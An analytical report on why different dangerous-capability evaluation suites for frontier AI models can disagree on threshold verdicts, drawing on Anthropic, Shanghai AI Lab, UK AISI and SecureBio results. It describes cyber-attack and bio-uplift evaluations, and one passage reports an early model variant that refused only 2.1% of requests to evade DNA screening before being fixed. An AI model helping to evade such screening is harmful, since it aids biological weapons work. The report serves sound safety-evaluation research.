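Although the scores correlate perfectly, the two companies would apply different safeguards to one model in five. If the thresholds were just as far apart but lay at 1.25 and 1.75 standard deviations above the average, the suites would disagree on about 7% of models, which would be among the most capable.

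When a model's true score lies between two suites' cuts, more precise measurement makes the suites disagree more often. Suppose a model has a true score of 60% on two suites, one with a cut of 55% and the other with a cut of 65%. With 50 independent tasks in each suite, the standard error is about 7 points and the suites disagree 64% of the time. With 200 tasks they disagree 86% of the time, and with 800 tasks more than 99% of the time. The shorter suites agree more often only because measurement error more often puts the model on the wrong side of one suite's cut.

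Astronomers had a similar problem with offsets between observers. *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* recounts how Nevil Maskelyne fired an assistant whose timings of stars did not agree with his own. Later investigators found that observers differed in consistent ways, so subtracting the usual difference would have reconciled the two men's timings, while taking more timings would not. Misaligned cuts are equally easy to repair once someone knows the gap, because a developer can move a cut without writing new tasks.

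If the same suite gives the "above" verdict in most disagreements, that is a strong sign of a gap between the cuts. In the table's example with misaligned cuts and a reliability of 0.90, one suite would give the "above" verdict in about 94% of disagreements, compared with half if the cuts matched. A consistent difference in elicitation would produce the same pattern, because it has much the same effect as moving a cut.

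### From a gap to a delay

If capability rises steadily, the suite with the higher cut will trigger safeguards later than the other by

delay = gap between the cuts / rate of progress

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index, and the best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If two suites' thresholds corresponded to scores 7 points apart on that index, the laxer suite would trigger safeguards six months after the stricter one. Meanwhile, a developer using the laxer suite could release models without the safeguards that a competitor using the stricter suite would have to apply to equally capable models. If the developer released a model every four months, the delay would cover one or two releases.

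For cyberattacks, researchers often measure progress by the length of tasks a model can complete, judged by how long they take a human expert. That length has been growing exponentially, so

delay = doubling time × log₂(longer task / shorter task)

If the stricter cut corresponds to tasks that take an expert one hour, and the laxer cut to tasks that take four hours, the gap is two doublings. The UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated the doubling time at 4.7 months in February 2026, which makes the delay 9.4 months. Its November 2025 estimate was 8 months, which would have made the delay 16 months. Lyptus Research tested models on a different suite and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. That makes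 the delay 11.4 months.

Models don't always improve steadily. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed the institute's hardest simulated network attack in every attempt, while both newer models solved it in every completed run. If a new model jumps past both cuts at once, the two suites trigger safeguards for the same release and the misalignment does no harm. The delay grows if progress slows while models are between the cuts.

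For most hazards, the rate of improvement is unknown. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for software engineering, mathematics and cyber capability, and added 34 cyber benchmarks for the cyber index. But according to its *Domain-specific ECI*, the method makes every domain rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so the indices can't show whether cyber ability is improving faster than mathematical ability.

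A delay also gives a rough rate of disagreement. If a panel consists of frontier models released evenly over two years of steady progress, error-free suites with cuts six months apart will disagree on 6/24, or 25%, of them. If the panel covers five years, they will disagree on only 10%. The delay describes misalignment better than the share of models they disagree on, because it doesn't depend on how many years the panel covers.

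A developer that tests less thoroughly than its rival could start safeguards later, even if both use the same threshold. Bova and colleagues compare two sets of tests with the same threshold, one four times as sensitive as the other, while the danger from AI rises by one unit per time step. When the tests detect the crossing at all, the more sensitive set does so after 0.5 steps on average and the other after 1.5.

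### Errors that both suites share

The formula for one model assumes independent errors, but developers may use some of the same public tasks or have the same AI model mark the answers. If both suites then put a model above more often than independence implies, by an extra probability *c*, the chance of disagreement becomes

*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*) − 2*c*

The probabilities *a* and *b* stay the same, so each suite is exactly as accurate as before. Consider a model that is truly above the threshold, with *a* and *b* both 70% and *c* either zero or 15%:

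| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both suites right | 49% | 64% |
| One right, one wrong | 42% | 12% |
| Both suites wrong | 9% | 24% |
| Accuracy of each suite | 70% | 70% |

Agreement rises from 58% to 88%, but the chance that both suites miss the danger also rises, from 9% to 24%. A regulator who commissioned the second test to check the first would therefore get much less protection from it.

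Across many models, shared errors raise the correlation. If the errors on the two suites correlate at *e*, then

*r* = ρ × √(reliability of A × reliability of B) + *e* × √((1 − reliability of A) × (1 − reliability of B))

With a true correlation of 0.90, reliabilities of 0.90 and *e* = 0.5, *r* rises from 0.81 to 0.86 and disagreement falls from 20% to 17%. An analyst who applied the usual correction for unreliability to 0.86 would estimate the true correlation at 0.96 and overstate how much the suites have in common. Schumacker notes that a corrected value above 1 indicates that the errors are not random, but the corrected value here is below 1, so the analyst would not see that sign.

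Weak elicitation in both suites is more dangerous, because it can mislead even when the remaining errors are independent. Suppose that, with good tools and a generous budget, each suite would put a dangerous model above the threshold 90% of the time. The suites would both be right 81% of the time and disagree 18% of the time. If both developers use poor tools and the chance falls to 10% on each suite, the suites still disagree 18% of the time, but they are both wrong 81% of the time.

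If one developer then improves its elicitation and the other does not, the probability that the two suites disagree rises to 82%. A rule that rewarded agreement alone would penalise the developer that had just started to get the right answer.

A shared limit on tokens could have this effect. AISI allows models only 2.5 million tokens per task to keep its cyber results comparable over time, which it says "understates what frontier models can do". GPT-5.5 succeeded in every attempt at five of AISI's six longest tasks under the limit, and in every attempt at the sixth once AISI removed the limit. AISI uses the limit to track a trend, but the limit would be a poor choice for a threshold test.

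### The missing inputs

Working alone, a developer with enough fresh tasks and comparable models could estimate its suite's reliability and the chance that a given model lands above the cut. Estimating the correlation between true scores, the gap between the cuts, and how far the suites share errors requires results from both suites on the same models. Detecting weak elicitation common to both suites also requires evidence from outside them. To estimate the delay, the developer would also need a rate of progress for the particular hazard.

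Modest uncertainty about these inputs can double the predicted disagreement rate. If the true correlation and both reliabilities are each between 0.80 and 0.95, *r* is between 0.64 and 0.90. With matched cuts at the median and independent errors, the two suites would then disagree on between 14% and 28% of models. Suites that measure the same ability could disagree on 20% of models because their reliabilities are both 0.81, or because they are perfectly reliable but their cuts are half a standard deviation apart. Developers could improve reliability by writing more tasks, and could align the cuts by moving one of them.

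## Why disagreement gathers near the threshold

If two suites disagree about 15% of models, that figure is an average over models with very different chances of getting conflicting verdicts. The few models closest to the cut score have about an even chance, while most models have almost none.

### Consistency for a single model

Take two parallel suites of 50 tasks, with a cut score of 30 on each, so that a model with 30 or more solved tasks counts as above. The chance of the same verdict twice is again *p*² + (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the chance of landing above the cut on one suite. If the tasks are independent, the figures are:

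| True success rate | Chance of landing above the cut | Chance of the same verdict twice |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.3% | 99% |
| 50% | 10% | 82% |
| 55% | 29% | 59% |
| 60% | 56% | 51% |
| 65% | 81% | 70% |
| 70% | 95% | 91% |
| 80% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A little algebra explains the shape of the curve:

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = ½ + 2(*p* − ½)²

The right-hand side is smallest, at one half, when the model is equally likely to land on either side of the cut. Because the distance from one half is squared, the value rises slowly at first as the model's chance of landing above the cut moves away from 50%. A model with a 60% chance gets the same verdict twice only 52% of the time, and one with a 70% chance only 58% of the time. A model therefore has to be far from the cut to get the same verdict reliably.

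With more than two tiers, consistency can fall below one half. Lee's general formula adds up the squared probabilities of landing in each tier. If a model has a 25% chance of landing in the lowest tier, 50% in the middle and 25% in the highest, two parallel suites put it in the same tier only 37.5% of the time. This can happen when a policy's two cut scores are so close together that measurement error can move a model's score across either one.

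A model whose true success rate is just below the cut can pass more often than not. In the 50-task example, a model with a true success rate of 59.5% passes about 53% of the time. The effect is larger on shorter tests. In *A priori reliability of tests with cut score*, Magnano, Tannoia and Andrà simulated a ten-question test with a pass mark of 6 and set the true threshold at the ability that gives an expected score of 6. People just below that ability wrongly passed 62% of the time. Rudner's normal-curve approximation, which can't produce an error rate above 50%, predicted 48%. Magnano and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the threshold instead at the ability that gives an even chance of passing.

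### How wide the uncertain band is

The uncertain band is the range around a cut score within which measurement error can plausibly flip the verdict. Its edges depend on how large a risk of a flip someone will accept. If a model needs at least a 90% chance of landing on the correct side, then roughly

width of the band = 2 × 1.28 × √(*c*(1 − *c*) / *n*)

where *c* is the cut score as a proportion and *n* is the number of independent tasks. The figure 1.28 is the number of standard errors that leaves a tenth of a normal curve beyond it. For a cut at 60%:

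| Number of tasks | Width of the band |
|---|---|
| 12 | 36 points |
| 50 | 18 points |
| 200 | 9 points |
| 800 | 4 points |
| 3,900 | 2 points |

Like the standard error, the band's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. If the 50 tasks fell into ten groups of five, and a model either solved or failed all the tasks in a group, the band would be about 40 points wide. Even at the edge of the band, two parallel suites disagree 18% of the time.

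Psychologists have a similar problem with short questionnaires that decide who receives treatment. In *On the Consistency of Individual Classification Using Short Scales*, Emons, Sijtsma and Meijer (2007) calculated how many people such tests classify consistently, meaning that a person would land on the correct side of the cut in at least 90% of repetitions. They assumed that the trait follows a normal curve and varied the test from 6 to 40 questions. They also varied the cut score, putting the top 50%, 25%, 10% or 5% of people in the treatment group. In the main calculations, every question had its difficulty exactly at the cut, where it gives the most information.

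These are the results for right-or-wrong questions of modest quality:

| Number of questions | Band as a share of the score scale | Consistently classified among those above the cut, if 50% are above | The same, if 5% are above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 46% | 17% |
| 12 | 37% | 61% | 31% |
| 20 | 28% | 70% | 42% |
| 40 | 20% | 79% | 55% |

The band's width closely follows the square-root rule. A 40-question test is 6.7 times as long as a 6-question test, so the band should shrink by a factor of about 2.6, the square root of 6.7. It shrinks by a factor of 2.5.

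Emons and colleagues also tried questions that separate people more sharply. On the six-question test, with half the group above the cut, these questions raised the share of people classified consistently from 46% to 66%. The band stayed the same width in points, but true scores spread further apart, so fewer fell inside it. Questions with five levels of credit instead of two narrowed the band from 50% to 29% of the scale, but true scores also bunched together on that scale, and the share classified consistently rose only from 46% to 52%.

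So in an AI test suite, partial credit can make the band look narrower without putting many more models clearly on one side of the threshold. Adding tasks and using tasks that separate models sharply both help more. Emons and colleagues recommend at least 20 questions for important decisions, and preferably 40. But if only 5% of the population is above the cut, 45% of those people are still inside the band with 40 questions of modest quality. A capability threshold that few models have reached is closer to this case than to one where half the population is above the cut.

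### Why an overall figure can flatter a suite

With six modest questions and 5% of people above the cut, the test consistently classifies 86% of the people below the cut but only 17% of those above it. The overall rate is still 83%, because 95% of people are below the cut. A test maker could therefore truthfully report 83% for a test that fails to consistently classify most of the people it is meant to find.

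A developer's panel of models can have the same effect. Suppose a developer runs the 50-task suite to get verdicts on three new models, with true success rates of 55%, 60% and 65%, and includes 17 older models that already have verdicts and have true success rates of 40%. Average consistency is about 93% over all 20 models but only about 60% over the three new ones.

Magnano and colleagues argue that an overall rate can't represent a test's intrinsic accuracy, because it depends on the abilities of the people who take the test. The curve for a single model, which shows consistency at each true success rate, doesn't depend on who else takes the test. If a developer publishes this curve, readers can apply it to any model that interests them.

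The way errors are defined can also make a test look more accurate than it is. In the 1960s the statistician Allan Birnbaum set two ability levels, one definitely low and the other definitely high, and counted neither verdict as an error for abilities between them. This is reasonable if differences within that range don't matter. But the wider the range, the more accurate the test appears, so a developer that uses this approach should state how many models fall within it.

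### Steps between models

If models were scattered at random over the whole range of scores, few would land in a band 18 points wide. But each developer releases a succession of models, and each usually improves on the last. If scores rise steadily, then

average number of releases in the band = width of the band / rise in score per release

If each of a developer's models scores 6 points higher than the last, about three models in a row will fall inside an 18-point band. If each scores 36 points higher, there is an even chance that none will.

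Tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 allow a rough comparison for biology. Anthropic asked groups of eight to ten people to spend up to two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups also had a model without safeguards. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic calculated the uplift by dividing each group's average grade by the control group's. It considered the risk acceptable if the uplift was 2.8 or less, and significantly higher if the uplift was 5 or more.

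| Model | Uplift |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.53 |

Opus 4 fell below the lower bar, but too narrowly for the result to be conclusive. People who used it averaged 63% and the control group averaged 25%, each plus or minus 13 points. If the control group had averaged 22% and the other score had stayed the same, the uplift would have been 2.86, just over the bar.

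The two bars are 2.2 apart, more than twice the difference between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4. No model could have reached the upper bar in this trial, because the control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would be an uplift of only 4. The trial could therefore only show that a model was below the lower bar or leave the question open.

On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated scores from 50% to 80% as a middle zone. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, both inside the zone, but Anthropic placed it below the threshold based on all the evidence. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%, so it was above the zone on one task and inside it on the other.

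A small number of attempts also leaves a wide range of uncertainty around a model's true success rate. In a software engineering check, Anthropic set the threshold at success in 20% of trials, and Sonnet 4 succeeded in 8 of 29, or 28%. A model whose true success rate was exactly 20% would do at least that well about one time in five. All the trials used the same task, so they are even weaker evidence of how the model would do on a different one.

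### The zone of ambiguity in biology

Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for helping people with basic technical training make such weapons. It therefore released the model in May 2025 under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included filters that block help with weapons of mass destruction, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights.

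Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed these safeguards. Its policy at the time required them both for models that had reached the threshold and for models it had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it. The company said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if further testing put Opus 4 below the threshold. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said the worry was that the model could help a novice terrorist.

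Two other tests, each used alone, would have put Opus 4 on opposite sides of the threshold. The first would have put it below, because the model beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic had set the bar at 27. The second, a virology test with images, would have put it above, because the model exceeded the experts' average of 22.1%, but so did Sonnet 3.7.

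In February 2026 Anthropic described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risks were low, but passing wasn't enough to show that they were high. A large trial it supported in a real laboratory also gave ambiguous results. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

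Uncertainty about where the threshold belongs is different from the measurement error in the 50-task example. More questions of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of how much biology a model knows, but not of how much knowledge a novice needs before the help becomes dangerous. The square-root rule therefore gives only the part of the band that comes from measurement error, and the real band can be much wider once doubt about the threshold is included.

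Anthropic had an interest in this account, because it gave the ambiguity as one of its reasons for restructuring its policy around commitments it considered more realistic. But the company had already taken on the burden of extra safeguards for a model that might not have needed them, which makes it less likely that the ambiguity was only an excuse.

For later models, the difficult judgment was whether they had reached the next threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It was still somewhat uncertain about Mythos 5.1 in September. Claude Opus 5.5 came three weeks later, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also places it below CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed "only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 across the company's chemical and biological tests, and it had not improved on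 several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. The next upgrade, Mythos 5.2, followed on 9 November, about ten weeks after Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

At least in biology, then, small improvements between models and frequent releases have produced a series of models for which the evidence is hard to interpret. Anthropic doesn't publish a single score for how far a model is from CB-2, so nobody outside the company can calculate how many more releases might be this hard to judge.

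### A measured case of an undecided verdict

Published results from a clinical benchmark illustrate the problem. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 AI models on Australian medical rules, such as which medicines the government subsidises and which vaccines it funds. Unlike on a hazard test, a high score is desirable, but the benchmark also has a threshold and a rule for deciding whether the best model clears it. The statistics would be the same for a dangerous capability.

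Before running any model, Epstein set a rule based on the 95% interval around the best model's score. Models fail if the whole interval is below the bar and pass if it is all above. If the interval crosses the bar, the test needs more questions. Epstein first set the bar at 90%, then raised it to 95% after seeing some results.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro had the best score, answering 127 of 137 questions correctly (92.7%). The interval runs from 87.1% to 96.0%, so the result is undecided at a threshold of 95% and would also be undecided at 90%. If the model kept scoring 92.7%, the test would need about 350 questions to put the whole interval below 95%.

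With 137 questions, a model fails if it answers 125 or fewer correctly and passes if it answers 136 or 137 correctly. Any score in between is inconclusive. Under this rule, 26 of the 28 models fail, and the results for the two highest-scoring models, GPT-6 Astra Pro and GPT-6 Astra, are inconclusive. The test therefore gives a clear result for 93% of the models but does not show whether the best available model reaches the threshold.

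In July, the best model's interval was entirely below the original threshold. By September, newer models had raised the top score into the uncertain range, though changes to the questions accounted for some of the increase.

The verdict would also become a fail if just two of the answers that Epstein marked correct for GPT-6 Astra Pro were wrong. Correcting a single outdated answer key had already raised the estimated number of questions the test would need from about 205 to about 350. Epstein wrote all the keys alone, and nobody has yet reviewed them independently, so more errors of this kind are a real possibility.

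### When a model jumps across the band

The argument that models crowd into the band around a threshold depends on capability rising in small steps, but some steps have been very large. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 several hundred attempts to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, and it succeeded twice. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Claude Mythos Preview, that model succeeded 181 times. A month earlier, the company had written that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls the new model's ability a "step-change" over earlier frontier models.

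If both models had a similar number of attempts, any cut score between 5% and 10% would have put Opus 4.6 clearly below it and Mythos Preview clearly above it. So one developer could have chosen 5% and another 10%, and they would still have agreed about both models. OpenAI's models made a similar jump on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network attack, as described earlier.

Some of the jump may come from the way such tests count success. Suppose an attack has ten steps and fails if any step fails. A model that completes each step 60% of the time succeeds in 0.6% of attacks, while one that completes each step 85% of the time succeeds in about 20%. A suite that scored the steps separately would record a smaller relative rise, from 60% to 85%. The full attack separates the two models more sharply, so fewer models will land near its threshold. It may also be a closer measure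 of the danger that matters, since an attacker gains little from completing nine of the ten steps.

Large jumps are therefore an exception, particularly for cyberattacks, but the next release won't necessarily bring one. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 was only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview on cyber tests. If progress slows like this just after a jump, and a higher threshold is nearby, several models in a row could be close to it.

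## Evidence of differing verdicts about AI models

Two organisations may reach different verdicts about an AI model because they define the threshold differently, and not only because of chance error, tests that measure different abilities, or misaligned cut-offs. In most of the real cases that can be checked using published results from 2025 and 2026, the organisations were judging slightly different things.

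### Shanghai's warning lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested 18 models from seven developers. It ran three of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 21 configurations. For each hazard, it assigned each model to one of three zones: green (routine release with monitoring), yellow (stronger protections and controlled release) or red (suspend development or release). No model reached a red zone.

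The yellow line is an early warning, so it resembles Google DeepMind's alert threshold more than a capability threshold. Both verdicts can be correct when a model is in the yellow zone but below its developer's threshold.

The laboratory expresses its results as safety scores, and a model enters the yellow zone when its score falls below the line. For hacking puzzles, the score is the share of puzzles the model fails to solve. For laboratory troubleshooting, it is the model's average error rate on two tests, and the line is the average error rate of human experts. For biological knowledge, it is the average of four figures: the error rates on two tests of dangerous knowledge and the refusal rates on two sets of harmful requests. The chemical score works in the same way, with three knowledge tests instead of two. Applying these formulas to the published results for three well-known models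 gives:

| Area | Yellow if below | Claude Sonnet 4 | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles | 60% | 77.5% (green) | 77.5% (green) | 80.0% (green) |
| Laboratory troubleshooting | 41.3% | 45.8% (green) | 45.1% (green) | 46.8% (green) |
| Biological knowledge and refusals | 55% | 56.5% (green) | 49.0% (yellow) | 33.8% (yellow) |
| Chemical knowledge and refusals | 51.3% | 47.9% (yellow) | 51.1% (yellow) | 39.8% (yellow) |

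Sonnet 4 was in the green zone for biological knowledge, which appears to match Anthropic's verdict two months earlier that the model was below the company's own threshold for biological weapons. It was green because it refused 94% of the harmful requests in one set and 88% in the other, even though it answered 83% of the questions on one test of dangerous biology correctly, compared with 60.5% for human experts. If only the two knowledge tests counted, Sonnet 4 would score 22%, below the line of about 30% and well inside the yellow zone. The only other green configuration of the 21 was Llama 3.1 8B, which had the lowest combined score on the knowledge tests.

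Refusals are a safeguard, so OpenAI tests versions of its models that almost never refuse. Shanghai's biological line is closer to a test of whether the model is safe as released than to a capability threshold. The two verdicts on Sonnet 4 match, but they are based on measurements of different things.

Chance may explain o4-mini's chemistry zone in the table. The model missed the green zone by less than 0.3 points, and the standard error of its score is about 0.9 points if the questions are independent. A new set of similar questions would put it in the green zone more than one time in three.

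On cyberattacks, none of the 21 configurations came near the yellow zone, which a model enters by solving more than 40% of the puzzles. The best, DeepSeek-R1, solved 25%. Sonnet 4 was in the green zone, but Anthropic has no cyber threshold and so no verdict to compare with that result. Weak elicitation is a bigger source of doubt here than chance. Each model attempted each puzzle once, with a limit of 30 messages, and the laboratory says it cannot rule out that frontier models have crossed its yellow lines. It gives a similar warning about laboratory troubleshooting, where it thinks better elicitation might already have pushed some models past the line.

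### Two tests of one skill

The Shanghai laboratory also ran two tests of the same skill on the same models, which allows a more direct check. BioLP-Bench asks the model to find an error planted in a laboratory protocol. ProtocolQA describes a procedure that has gone wrong and asks a multiple-choice question about how to fix it. Human experts score 38.4% on BioLP-Bench and 79.0% on ProtocolQA.

The laboratory averages the two tests. Suppose instead that two developers had each adopted one of them and set the cut at the experts' score. Their verdicts on the 21 configurations would have been:

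| | ProtocolQA: above | ProtocolQA: below |
|---|---|---|
| BioLP-Bench: above | 0 | 2 |
| BioLP-Bench: below | 0 | 19 |

ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench give the same verdict on 90% of configurations, but kappa is zero. ProtocolQA puts every configuration below the threshold, so its verdicts don't help predict which ones BioLP-Bench would put above it. The tests disagree on Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, the two models that score better than experts on BioLP-Bench.

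Misaligned thresholds could partly explain the disagreements, since "expert level" on one test need not match "expert level" on the other. But no change to the ProtocolQA threshold would make the two tests agree on every model. The threshold would have to drop to 63.9% to put Sonnet 4 above it, and that would also put DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning above it. All three are below the experts on BioLP-Bench, so the number of disagreements would rise from two to three.

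Chance is also unlikely to explain the largest gaps. DeepSeek-R1 came within about 2 points of the experts on ProtocolQA but fell more than 17 points short of them on BioLP-Bench. BioLP-Bench has 800 test cases, which gives a standard error of less than 2 points if the cases are independent. The tests seem to measure partly different abilities, since BioLP-Bench involves finding an unannounced error, while ProtocolQA involves choosing among suggested repairs. The marking also differs, because another AI model grades the answers on BioLP-Bench.

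Across the 21 configurations, scores on the two tests correlate at about 0.71, close to the median correlation that Epoch AI found between general benchmarks. If each test's threshold is set at its median score, the arccosine formula predicts that two tests with this correlation will put about 25% of models on different sides. When the ten highest-scoring configurations on each test count as above the threshold, the tests put four of the 21, or 19%, on different sides. That is reasonably close to the prediction for so small a panel, though the panel includes several versions of the same models. One laboratory also ran both tests with the same settings, whereas two developers using their own tools and budgets would have had more ways to reach different verdicts.

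### Where Shanghai and London tested the same models

A later edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the cyber tests, but not the biological ones, on newer models. On a set of simulated attacks called PACEbench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.335, GPT-5.2 scored 0.280 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.161, where 1 means complete success. All three scores are below the yellow line of 0.5 that the laboratory set for PACEbench in 2025, but the new edition expanded the test to 32 environments, so the old line may no longer mark the same level of ability.

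The new edition's text and score table are also inconsistent. According to the text, no model got past any of the three defended systems, but the table lists one success each for Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and a third model. If the text is right, Sonnet 4.5's score falls from about 0.34 to 0.27. It would stay on the same side of the old line, but an error of the same size could change the verdict on a model that scored 0.52.

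Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both failed to complete a full chain of attacks in Shanghai's tests. Both also attempted the UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* identifies a later model as the first to complete it, so both failed there too. The separately built tests therefore agree about both models, but the match is weak, because two tests that are both too hard for a model will always show it failing. Neither model was close to finishing in Shanghai, where the better of the two stalled after breaking into the first machine.

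### Thresholds that ask different questions

Developers' own verdicts on biological weapons differed in the first half of 2026. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of how models handle hazardous biology requests, brings several of them together:

| Developer | Model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | Needs safeguards equivalent to ASL-3, but below CB-2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | High |
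| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | Below the critical capability level, but at the alert threshold |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below the critical capability level |

The verdicts could mean either that Google's models were less dangerous or that Google's threshold was harder to reach. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing how GPT-5.5 does on Google's tests or how Gemini 3 Pro does on OpenAI's.

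The safeguards also differed less than the verdicts did, because Google deployed precautionary protections for both Gemini models. A regulator who looked only at the verdicts would have overestimated how differently the companies were treating their models.

Successive verdicts from one developer can also depend on each other. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.7 effectively unchanged from Opus 4.6 in this area, then acknowledged that Opus 4.8 without safeguards would probably match or exceed Opus 4.7. Comparisons like these save a lot of testing, but if a company misjudges one model and uses that verdict to judge the next, two or three matching verdicts can all rest on the same mistake.

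Anterola and colleagues argue that a single cyberattack capability could meet OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. OpenAI's definition concerns what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's concerns how much extra harm would result. A model that can automate whole attacks on hardened targets would meet OpenAI's definition, but if the people most likely to use it could already carry out those attacks with ordinary tools, the extra harm might be too small to meet Google DeepMind's.

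This disagreement would come from the definitions alone. Longer test suites would not reduce it, and neither company could fix it by changing its cut score, because the two verdicts depend on different facts. The size of the extra harm depends on attackers and defenders as well as on the model.

The argument is based on the wording of the policies, not on a case in which two companies judged the same model. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as High for cybersecurity, but that does not show how Google would have classified it. Anterola and colleagues also think the two thresholds describe roughly the same harm, so they consider a common floor feasible at this level. If they are right, the definitions would conflict only for some models, probably those whose technical ability exceeds their practical effect.

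### The same attack, a newer model

AISI calls its simulated company network The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The Decoder reports that the network has around 20 machines in four sections and that the AI model enters it without any login details.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the attack in three of ten attempts, averaging 22 steps across all ten. In May, AISI reported six completions in ten attempts. It had received a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development, under the same public name. The test had not become easier.

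The older checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed one simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10, a difference that could be due to chance. If the two checkpoints were equally capable and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, the newer checkpoint would have at least six of those successes about 18% of the time. A second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence of a real improvement, because the older checkpoint could not complete it and the newer one did so in three of ten attempts.

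Whether this difference changes the verdict depends on where the developer sets the threshold. If it were five completions in ten attempts, the first result would be below it and the second above. A model with a true success rate of 45%, the average of the two results, would reach that threshold about half the time. If the threshold were a single completion, both results would reach it, and a model with a true success rate of 20% would do so about 89% of the time.

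Ten attempts are also too few to rank models that are close in ability. GPT-5.5 completed the same attack twice in ten attempts according to The Decoder, and three times according to AISI's May results. A difference of one completion could easily be luck. GPT-5.5 looks about as successful as the older checkpoint of Mythos Preview and only half as successful as the newer one, but a gap of that size between two equally good models would not be surprising either.

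The comparison matters because the two companies described the dangers of their models differently. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough that it started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts how sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. AISI's results come from too few attempts to settle the argument.

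AISI's results also can't show that either model meets OpenAI's High level. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access. The simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, while OpenAI's definition refers to reasonably hardened targets. Two testers who accept all of AISI's numbers could still disagree about the verdict if they have different expectations of how much harder a defended network would be to attack.

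### When outsiders check a developer's verdict

SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. SecureBio received access on 26 October, gave OpenAI its first findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports mixed changes since earlier models but no distinct step change in biological ability.

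The choice of test could change which model falls above a threshold. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, roughly 3 points more than GPT-6 Astra, and did slightly better on a test about human pathogens. But it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on molecular biology, on highly specialised biological knowledge and on a task that involves evading DNA suppliers' checks on orders. If a developer set a threshold between the two models' scores, only GPT-6.2 Astra would be above it on the virology test, and only GPT-6 Astra would be above it on the molecular biology test.

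That conflict disappears when the thresholds are set at expert level. GPT-6.2 Astra scored far above the median human expert on all of SecureBio's knowledge tests. Experts scored 21.6% on the virology test, so a small difference between the two models' scores doesn't change the verdict.

SecureBio's most important finding was that an early variant of the model refused only 2.1% of requests to evade DNA screening. OpenAI had switched off this variant's external biological filters so that SecureBio could test whether the model itself would refuse. Earlier models tested in the same way had refused every time. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request. All the variants with full production safeguards had also refused every time.

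Verdicts on "GPT-6.2 Astra" are hard to compare because the name covered variants that behaved in opposite ways. Under a formula like Shanghai's, where each refusal test contributes a quarter of the biological score, a rise from 2.1% to 100% on one test would raise the score by more than 24 points. That could move the model from yellow to green with no loss of biological knowledge.

SecureBio measured capabilities and safeguards, and its scores do not establish whether the model meets OpenAI's High or Critical level. An outside review of Claude Mythos 5.1 came closer to a second verdict, agreeing with Anthropic that the model was unlikely to have crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

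That agreement is only limited reassurance, because the reviewers worked from evidence that Anthropic had published. If Anthropic's tests had understated what the model could do, the reviewers would probably have reached the same wrong conclusion. They suspected that this might have happened on one task, which was to design RNA sequences. Anthropic gave the model two hours of computing time and a million tokens, and the reviewers estimated that the human participants had two to ten times as many resources.

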